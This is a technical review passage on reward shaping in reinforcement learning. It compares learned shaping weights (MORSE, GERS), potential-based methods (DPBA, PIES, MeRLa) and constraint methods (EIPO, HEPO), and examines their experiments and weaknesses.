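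The plain gradient did much worse in the hard version, which used several hints with random signs, and it often failed to recover. MORSE's performance stayed stable. This test is harder than the one on cart-pole, where BiPaRS recovered from a single reversed hint by gradient alone.

MORSE recovers partly by drawing new random weights. With three hints, one draw in eight has all the signs right. If one training epoch is one batch of experience, the walker's run had about 24 opportunities to restart, and 24 draws would include at least one with the right signs 96 per cent of the time. But with nine hints, only one draw in 512 has every sign right, so the four-legged robot's roughly 20 opportunities would give a 4 per cent chance. That robot's weights were restricted to between 0 and 1, so the trial did not require MORSE to find the right signs.

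Twenty draws are also too few to cover a space of nine weights, even with the signs fixed. MORSE still succeeded, which suggests that many different weightings work for this robot, or that the gradient can improve most starting points once the signs are right.

### What each part of MORSE contributes

The researchers removed one part of the method at a time on the hard MuJoCo tasks. Restarts without gradient updates did worse than the full method, so the outer gradient helps once the weights are in a reasonable region. Restarting at fixed intervals, regardless of success rate, made the system abandon weights that already worked. Random jumps were nearly as good as novel ones for the hopper, where many weightings succeed, but were slower for the walker. Keeping the old policy after a jump also hurt performance, because a policy that has settled into one way of moving explores too little to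 benefit from a new reward.

Xie and colleagues also replaced the implicit gradient with a meta-gradient of the kind BiPaRS uses. Without restarts, the two performed about equally well. They suggest that both get stuck in the same kind of local optimum. If so, a more accurate outer gradient would not have helped either.

The time between restarts matters a lot. If it is too short, the policy can't adapt to the new weights before the system evaluates them, so good weights look bad. If it is too long, the system tries only a few weightings per run. The outer learning rate mattered much less, even when it varied by a factor of 1,000, probably because the system capped the size of the updates and kept the weights within fixed limits.

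The printed formula for the outer gradient omits the scaling factor that BARFI uses, so its series converges only if the curvature is moderate. The formula's sign is correct only if the inner objective is written as a loss to be minimized. Xie and colleagues advise users to monitor the series and skip an update when it diverges.

One run takes less than an hour and a half on a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. That costs little compared with an engineer's time, and it takes far less computation than training the 100 separate policies behind the walker's map.

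The learned weights can also be reused. The researchers ran MORSE eight times on a simulated quadcopter, froze the eight learned rewards, and trained new policies from scratch while varying the quadcopter's mass and starting position. These policies performed about as well as ones trained with the expert reward. The final weights therefore work when fixed, and the first policies' success did not come only from the weights changing during training.

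None of these tests shows that the weights need to depend on the state. Xie and colleagues define the weights as functions of the state, but each jump picks one number per hint, and their plots show every weighting as a single point. They don't compare MORSE with a version that learns only constant weights.

### Outer loops without gradients

If the outer gradient is unreliable, a system can instead try different weights, train with them and keep the ones that work. The most detailed recent example is GERS ("Generalization via Evolutionary Reward Shaping"), from *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. It is meant to train robots that can cope with changes in physics, such as a different mass or friction.

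GERS begins with a policy trained on the true reward for 30 million steps. It then adds a shaping reward, a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state and action. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, draws 60 sets of weights from a normal distribution. GERS trains a copy of the policy with each set for about 82,000 steps and scores the copies on the true reward in 25 validation environments with altered physics. CMA-ES then shifts the distribution towards the weights that scored best, and the best policy becomes the starting point for the next round.

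The table shows the average true return in 100 new environments and the standard deviation over five trials. Domain randomization, the usual approach to this problem, trains a single policy directly on varied physics.

| Robot | True reward, one environment | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
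| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS beat ordinary training on all four robots, although the difference for the ant was smaller than the spread between trials. GERS used the validation environments only for scoring, whereas domain randomization used them for training.

However, the improvement may come from selection rather than shaping. GERS picks the best of 60 policies in each of up to 100 rounds. Even if all 60 trained on the same reward, some would do better by chance, and repeated selection would accumulate those gains. The paper acknowledges this and proposes running the same selection with an unmodified reward, which would show whether the shaping helps.

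The method also needs a lot of computation. A hundred rounds of 60 candidates use about 490 million training steps, 16 times as many as the initial training. The candidates can run in parallel, but the paper gives this amount of computation as the reason for running only five trials per robot. CMA-ES had not fully converged by the end.

For a designer with a doubtful hint, selection has the advantage of limiting the damage from a bad weight. In BiPaRS, a bad early weight damages the only policy. GERS trains 60 copies and discards 59, so a copy damaged by a bad weight is usually discarded. A hint that does harm slowly could still survive, because each copy trains only briefly before GERS ranks it. If no copy earns any true reward, the ranking is arbitrary, so evolution doesn't solve the problem of a missing reward signal. The trials used no human hints and only tested rewards that arrive at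 every step.

Evolution also becomes harder as the number of weights grows. GERS has one weight for each number in the state and action, which makes 23 for HalfCheetah. Using a separate weight for each hint in each region of the state space could easily require hundreds.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) takes a middle course. A model called the proposer writes the reward as a short program, an inner loop trains a policy on it, and the policy's validation score v becomes the proposer's own reward. The proposer learns from

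E[ v · ∇ log (probability of writing that program) ]

This is the ordinary policy gradient applied to the outer loop, with a whole reward program as the action. It makes programs that led to high scores more likely without differentiating through the inner training, so the inner loop can use any algorithm and run for as long as the designer likes. But the gradient estimate is noisier than one obtained by differentiating through the policy's updates, and each score requires a training run. The proposer also chooses the form of the reward, not just the weight on a designer's shaping reward.

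In *ERFSL* (2026), a language model runs the outer search. It proposes five sets of weights for the parts of a reward, reads a summary of the training results and suggests five adjustments. Each weight is the same in every state, so the method can reduce a shaping reward that is too strong everywhere but can't keep it in some states and remove it in others.

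## Comparison with methods that limit harm by rule or constraint

Instead of learning a weight for every state, simpler methods use a fixed rule to limit the harm from a doubtful shaping reward. Potential-based shaping restricts the form of the shaping reward, and a decay schedule removes it after a set time. A constraint requires the finished policy to earn at least as much true reward as some reference policy. None of these methods differentiates through the policy's training, and most adjust at most one number during training.

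### The dispute over policy invariance

In 2020, a reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues objected that BiPaRS gives up policy invariance. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the hint, whereas BiPaRS recovers them only if both of its loops learn well enough. Hu and colleagues replied that when a neural network represents the policy, using the hints to learn a good policy matters more than invariance. The reviewer called this debatable, arguing that designers take great care over the true reward and so want shaping to leave its optimal policies unchanged. The reviewer added that a good policy learned without invariance "has more to thank luck". Another reviewer, who was more favourable, also called the loss of invariance problematic.

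Invariance guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that a neural network with limited experience will find it. The reviewer is right, however, that an outer loop gives weaker protection, because no theorem guarantees that an agent already following a bad hint will recover.

Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can raise its variance, which supports Hu and colleagues. In the two-action task, an agent that chooses A half the time makes an update of 0.5 after A and 0 after B, which averages 0.25. If the designer gives the starting state a potential of 10, the reward for each action falls by 10. The updates become −4.5 and 5, which still average 0.25 but have 361 times the variance. A potential of 0.5, the true value of the state under this policy, would make both updates exactly 0.25, with no variance.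 PPO already subtracts an estimate of this value, so even a perfect potential adds little.

### Dynamic potential-based advice

Potentials are also awkward to write. A designer can easily reward an agent for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans, but assigning each state a number so that the differences between states produce that reward is much harder. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which learns the potentials from any hint the designer supplies. Hu and colleagues used DPBA as a baseline for BiPaRS.

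DPBA keeps two tables of values. One is the usual table Q of expected returns. The other, Φ, contains a potential for each state and action, and the agent learns it as if it were a value estimate for the negative of the hint:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [−f(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

Here β is a learning rate, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The agent trains on the true reward plus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Once Φ converges, the bracketed term averages zero, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals f(s, a) on average. The agent therefore receives the designer's hint in what looks like potential-based form.

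Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in Harutyunyan and colleagues' proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as Φ starts at zero. From any step t onward, the shaping rewards cancel in pairs and add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at step t. The proof used the initial potential Φ₀ instead, which is correct only for the first action the agent ever takes. Since Φₜ depends on the action, it changes which action looks best. To recover the optimal policy, an agent has to choose the action with the highest Q + Φₜ, but DPBA agents choose by Q alone.

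If the shaping reward equals f on average once the potentials have settled, a DPBA agent is training on r + f, the plain sum that DPBA was meant to improve on. It would circle the centre of the grid like any other agent given the raw bonus.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and bad advice that gave a reward of 1 for each move away from it. The agents learned with Sarsa, a standard method that updates each action's value from the reward and the value of the next action taken. Over 50 runs, the DPBA agents never settled on the optimal policy, even when the researchers raised the initial rate of random moves from 10 to 50 per cent. The problem had not appeared in the 2015 experiments because they used only good advice.

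#### A correction that spoils good advice

Choosing actions by Q + Φₜ fixed the method's failure with bad advice, and the agents reached the optimal policy. With good advice, however, they learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

The reason is that the Q table lags behind the Φ table. Suppose the agent takes an advised action for the first time, the advice gives a reward of 1, and all values start at zero. The shaping reward for that step is zero because the potentials are still zero, so Q does not change. With β = 0.1, Φ for the action then drops to −0.1. The agent now scores the advised action at −0.1 and every untried action at 0, so it avoids the advised action. Q eventually catches up, but by then the advice has slowed the agent's learning.

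#### The consequences for BiPaRS

In the cart-pole test with the reversed hint, DPBA did as badly as plain addition. Once its potentials settle, DPBA is equivalent to plain addition, so the experiment in effect included the same baseline twice. The result looks like a failure of potential-based shaping because Hu and colleagues describe DPBA as a way of turning any reward into potentials. The same duplication affects the simulated robot tests, where DPBA was one of three rival methods.

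The reviewer who raised the flaw suggested two replacements, ordinary potential-based shaping and a 2003 version by Wiewiora and colleagues. In the 2003 version, the potential may depend on the action, and the agent adds it back when choosing an action. Either replacement would have tested BiPaRS against a method that really is invariant. The BiPaRS experiments include no such test, so they can't settle the dispute.

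### Policy invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method called *policy invariant explicit shaping*, or PIES, which leaves the reward alone and applies the hint when the agent chooses an action. It works as follows:

1. The agent learns Q from the true reward only.
2. It learns Φ from the negative of the hint, as in DPBA.
3. When it is not exploring at random, it takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). Subtracting Φ favours actions that lead to more of the hint.
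4. The number ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches zero, where C is a constant that the experimenter chooses.

After C episodes, the hint has no influence, and the agent acts on values that never included it. If the agent keeps exploring, it can then converge to the optimal policy like any other Sarsa learner.

In BiPaRS terms, ξ is a single shaping weight that changes on a schedule. Q is the current policy's expected true return and −Φ is its expected return from the shaping reward f, so Q − ξΦ is its expected return on r + ξf. If the estimates are accurate, a PIES agent therefore chooses actions as an agent trained on r + ξf would. The advantage of keeping Q and Φ in separate tables is that the agent does not have to unlearn the old reward when ξ falls.

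On the grid with the centre bonus and C = 100, the weight stays above 0.039 until the 98th episode, so circling remains attractive for almost the whole schedule. The agent may then have to learn the route to the goal nearly from scratch, but the hint delays learning by at most about 100 episodes. None of the learned-weight methods can guarantee such a limit.

C is hard to choose. On the two-by-two grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried four values and found that 5 episodes worked best for the bad advice and 50 for the good. On two larger tasks with good advice, the best values were 100 for a 20-by-20 grid and 200 for cart-pole, and PIES learned faster than plain Sarsa on both. But a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has no basis for choosing between 5 and 50, and would discard the advice if they knew it was bad. Hu and colleagues also knew which kind of advice they had when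 they set their outer learning rate 50 times higher for the reversed hint.

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the fixed schedule in PIES may cause the agent to waste samples on bad advice and drop good advice too early. It proposes replacing the schedule with a bandit algorithm, which learns from results which of several options works best.

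### Shaping kept close to potential form

Potential-based shaping is also used to train language models on human feedback. In this training, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. MeRLa, the method in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026), adds a learned shaping term, multiplied by 0.3, to that score.

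A small network learns the shaping term on 64 auxiliary tasks before the main training starts, and then stays fixed. Its training objective has three parts. One rewards it for scoring preferred responses above rejected ones, and another for spreading its scores out. The third, the *conservation loss*, is the squared distance between the shaping term and the nearest one with a potential-based form. For that form, Chu gives every partial response y₁…yₜ to a prompt x a potential φ and adds up the changes as the response grows:

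Σₜ [γφ(x, y₁…yₜ) − φ(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Chu states that invariance is exact only when the conservation loss is zero. The loss was 0.0034 at the end of this stage, and Chu calculates that this has a negligible effect on how the policy ranks its options.

This reasoning leaves out the end of the response. With γ = 1, the sum reduces to the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. The language model generates the finished response, so the sum depends on the model's behaviour. Any scoring of finished responses fits this form, including one that ranks bad responses above good ones, and a conservation loss of zero would not rule out such a scoring. Invariance requires every finished response to have the same potential, as with the final state of an episode.

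Chu's results suggest that the shaping is not invariant. The main experiments used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. Invariant shaping would add the same amount to all their scores and have no effect. Instead, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers, rose from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 44.5 to 53.4 per cent. The network must have changed which responses score highest, so it acts more as an improvement to the reward model than as a safe hint. Removing the conservation loss lowered performance by about 3 per cent, so that loss may still help limit how far the network departs from the original scores. The experiments used only one model, with eight billion parameters, and did not include misleading hints.

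### A constraint based on the true reward

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) limits harm by constraining the agent's results rather than the form of the shaping reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* for novelty bonuses, which help an agent explore but can also distract it. They suggest it might also work for other kinds of shaping.

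EIPO trains two policies. The mixed policy π learns from the true reward and the bonus, and the reference policy learns from the true reward alone. The mixed policy should collect as much of both rewards as it can, on the condition that it earns as much true return as the best policy for the true reward. EIPO enforces this condition with a multiplier α, which is never negative. The mixed policy trains on

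(1 + α) · r + f

where f is now the bonus, and α changes after each round by

α ← α − β [J(π) − J(reference)]

where J is the true return and β a step size. When the mixed policy falls behind the reference, α rises and the true reward counts for more. When it moves ahead, α falls and the bonus regains influence.

Dividing the training reward by 1 + α does not change how policies rank, so EIPO in effect gives the bonus a shaping weight of 1/(1 + α). That weight is at most 1 and always above zero, so EIPO can outweigh a bonus but cannot remove it entirely or invert it. On the grid, α would have to exceed 24.6 before an agent with the centre bonus preferred to walk to the goal.

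In the two-action task, the reference policy soon learns to choose A, while the mixed policy starts to follow the hint towards B. The gap between their true returns pushes α up, and once α is above 1, the mixed policy turns back towards A. This correction gets stronger as the mixed policy gets worse, whereas the outer gradient of BiPaRS shrinks as its policy gets worse. If the mixed policy chooses A in 1 per cent of episodes and the reference policy in 99 per cent, the gap is 0.98. For a policy that chooses A in 1 per cent of episodes, the BiPaRS gradient is 0.00019.

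This advantage depends on a competent reference policy. If the true reward is so rare that the reference never finds it, both policies receive none and α does not change. EIPO also estimates the gap in true reward between the two policies using episodes from only one of them. This estimate is reliable when the policies behave similarly, but a badly misled policy behaves differently from the reference.

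#### Sixty-one Atari games

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five random seeds for each, and reported the probability that one method scores higher than another on a game. Training with a novelty bonus added in a fixed proportion beat training on the game score alone with a probability of 0.49, so the bonus did not help on average. EIPO beat training on the game score alone with a probability of 0.65.

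EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. The multiplier α rose over time in most games, as such a schedule assumes, but fell in some. In Carnival, a late fall in α coincided with a jump in the score. The researchers also searched for the best fixed weight in a handful of games, but no single weight helped consistently.

Chen and colleagues also tested a 2021 method by Schäfer and colleagues, adapted to use the same bonus. It keeps the mixed policy close to the reference but sets no constraint on true return. It did no better than the plain bonus, so Chen and colleagues conclude that this constraint plays a key part in EIPO's gain. Results with a different novelty bonus were less consistent, and Chen and colleagues think the starting value and step size of α may need adjusting to the bonus.

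### A constraint based on the hint

EIPO's reference is weak when the true reward is sparse, as it often is in robotics. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, therefore train the reference on the designer's hint alone. Their method, HEPO ("Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization"), solves

maximize J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

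where H is the expected return from the hint and π_H the policy trained only on the hint. The argument is practical. Engineers already train robots on hand-written rewards, so a new method should at least match what those rewards achieve on the real task.

The multiplier works as in EIPO. The policy trains on (1 + α) · r + f, and α starts at zero. α rises when the policy earns less true return than π_H and falls when it earns more, but never below zero. Each policy collects half of the episodes in a round, and both learn from all of them. HEPO therefore needs no more experience than PPO, although it must store two policies. The estimated gap in true return is noisy, so HEPO uses the median of the last eight estimates to update α.

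#### When the reference is also misled

The constraint is strict when the hint is good, because π_H then performs well on the task, but very loose when the hint is bad and π_H performs badly.

In the two-action task, π_H learns to choose B, which earns no true reward. The policy trained on the sum also moves towards B, but more slowly, because the true reward favours A. After one update from equal probabilities, it chooses A with probability 0.438, compared with 0.378 for π_H. It therefore earns more true reward than π_H, its reference, so α stays at zero. This continues until both policies always choose B, when the constraint still holds because both earn zero true reward. Always choosing B is the exact solution of HEPO's problem, because it earns the largest sum of hint and true reward that the constraint allows, but EIPO's constraint would rule it out.

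The same happens on the grid, where an agent trained only on the centre bonus goes in circles and earns no true reward, so HEPO permits circling. In Gupta and colleagues' CartPole test with the misaligned hint, the constraint would require the agent to keep the pole up for only about nine steps.

HEPO therefore protects against hints that work fairly well but keep the agent from doing better. Lee and colleagues give the example of a reward for walking like a human, which helps a robot learn to walk but stops it from finding a faster gait. When a hint is thoroughly misleading, HEPO reduces to simply adding the hint to the task reward. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee HEPO will converge to the optimal policy.

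### HEPO on 29 robot tasks

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine tasks from IsaacGym, a robot simulator, and 20 from Bi-DexHands, a set of tasks for pairs of robot hands. The IsaacGym tasks involve walking robots, flying robots, and robot arms and hands that manipulate objects. The Bi-DexHands tasks include opening doors, stacking blocks and using scissors. In most tasks, the true reward was either progress towards a destination or 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The hints were the hand-engineered rewards that come with the benchmarks.

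They compared HEPO with six alternatives, with five random seeds for each:

- the hint alone
- the true reward alone
- the sum of the two, with a fixed weight of 1
- potential-based shaping
- HuRL, which changes the strength of the hint on a schedule
- EIPO

Only HEPO did better than training with the hint alone, beating it with a probability of 62 per cent. The plain sum did slightly worse than the hint alone. EIPO and HuRL did better than the true reward alone but no better than the hint alone. Lee and colleagues also changed only the reference policy in HEPO on three of the tasks, and a reference trained on the true reward gave notably worse results. The choice of reference therefore explains at least part of HEPO's lead over EIPO.

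These results come from tests with good hints. Experts had refined the benchmark rewards, and some include the true reward. For example, the hint for Ant, a four-legged robot, includes a term for progress, which the true reward also measures. With hints like these, a policy trained on the hint alone is a strong reference for HEPO's constraint.

Potential-based shaping did no better than the true reward alone. That fits Gupta and colleagues' result, but the comparison has the same weakness as theirs. Lee and colleagues used the hint itself as the potential, although many hints depend on the action.

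### Rewards written by non-experts

Lee and colleagues also tested hints of more doubtful quality. They asked 12 graduate students with different levels of experience in machine learning and robotics to write a reward for FrankaCabinet, an IsaacGym task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The students had a short time to write the reward, train a policy with it, watch videos of the result and revise the reward. One group trained with HEPO and the other with PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit the same algorithm.

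The researchers then trained new policies with each of the 12 finished rewards. The table gives the results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is PPO trained on the benchmark's own reward. Each score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Method | Score | 95% interval | Probability of beating the hint alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the hint alone | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.50 |
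| HuRL | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.22 |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 0.85 to 1.03 | 0.73 |

HEPO came close to expert-level performance with rewards written by non-experts, and it did clearly better than the hint alone for nine of the 12. This is the most realistic test of imperfect hints described so far, because it used mistakes that people actually made. Some students chose poor weights for sensible terms. One set the penalty for large actions to 1, while the benchmark uses 7.5.

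Two of the students had given the distance term the wrong sign, so their reward functions favored moving the arm away from the cabinet. These are the closest cases to a planted misleading hint. A policy trained on such a reward alone would rarely if ever open the cabinet, so almost any policy would satisfy the constraint and HEPO should behave like plain addition. The overall score is little evidence of how HEPO handled these two rewards. They account for two of the 12 rewards, or a sixth of the runs, and the interquartile mean discards the worst quarter, so HEPO could have failed completely with both and still scored 0.94.

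Across the 12 rewards, HEPO's score also had a correlation of 0.9 with the score of the hint alone. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that HEPO will improve as hints get better, but it also means that HEPO tended to do worse with worse hints.

The comparison leaves out an important baseline, plain addition of the hint and the true reward, which was included on the 29 benchmark tasks. HEPO receives the true reward and PPO on the hint alone does not, so some of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.94 may come from adding the true reward and some from adjusting α. Including plain addition would have separated the two effects.

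### No comparison with state-dependent weights

None of the baselines in either experiment learns state-dependent weights. Lee and colleagues mention BiPaRS and BARFI only as related work. They point out that HEPO accepts any hint, including a learned one, so a designer could combine the two approaches. The 2025 trials of MORSE don't compare the two approaches either, since they included only the outer gradient and expert weights.

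HEPO and EIPO use a single multiplier, so they could not cancel a hint only near the start, as BARFI did on the grid. A natural first test would compare HEPO, EIPO and BiPaRS on cart-pole with the mixed hint, giving each method the same amount of experience.
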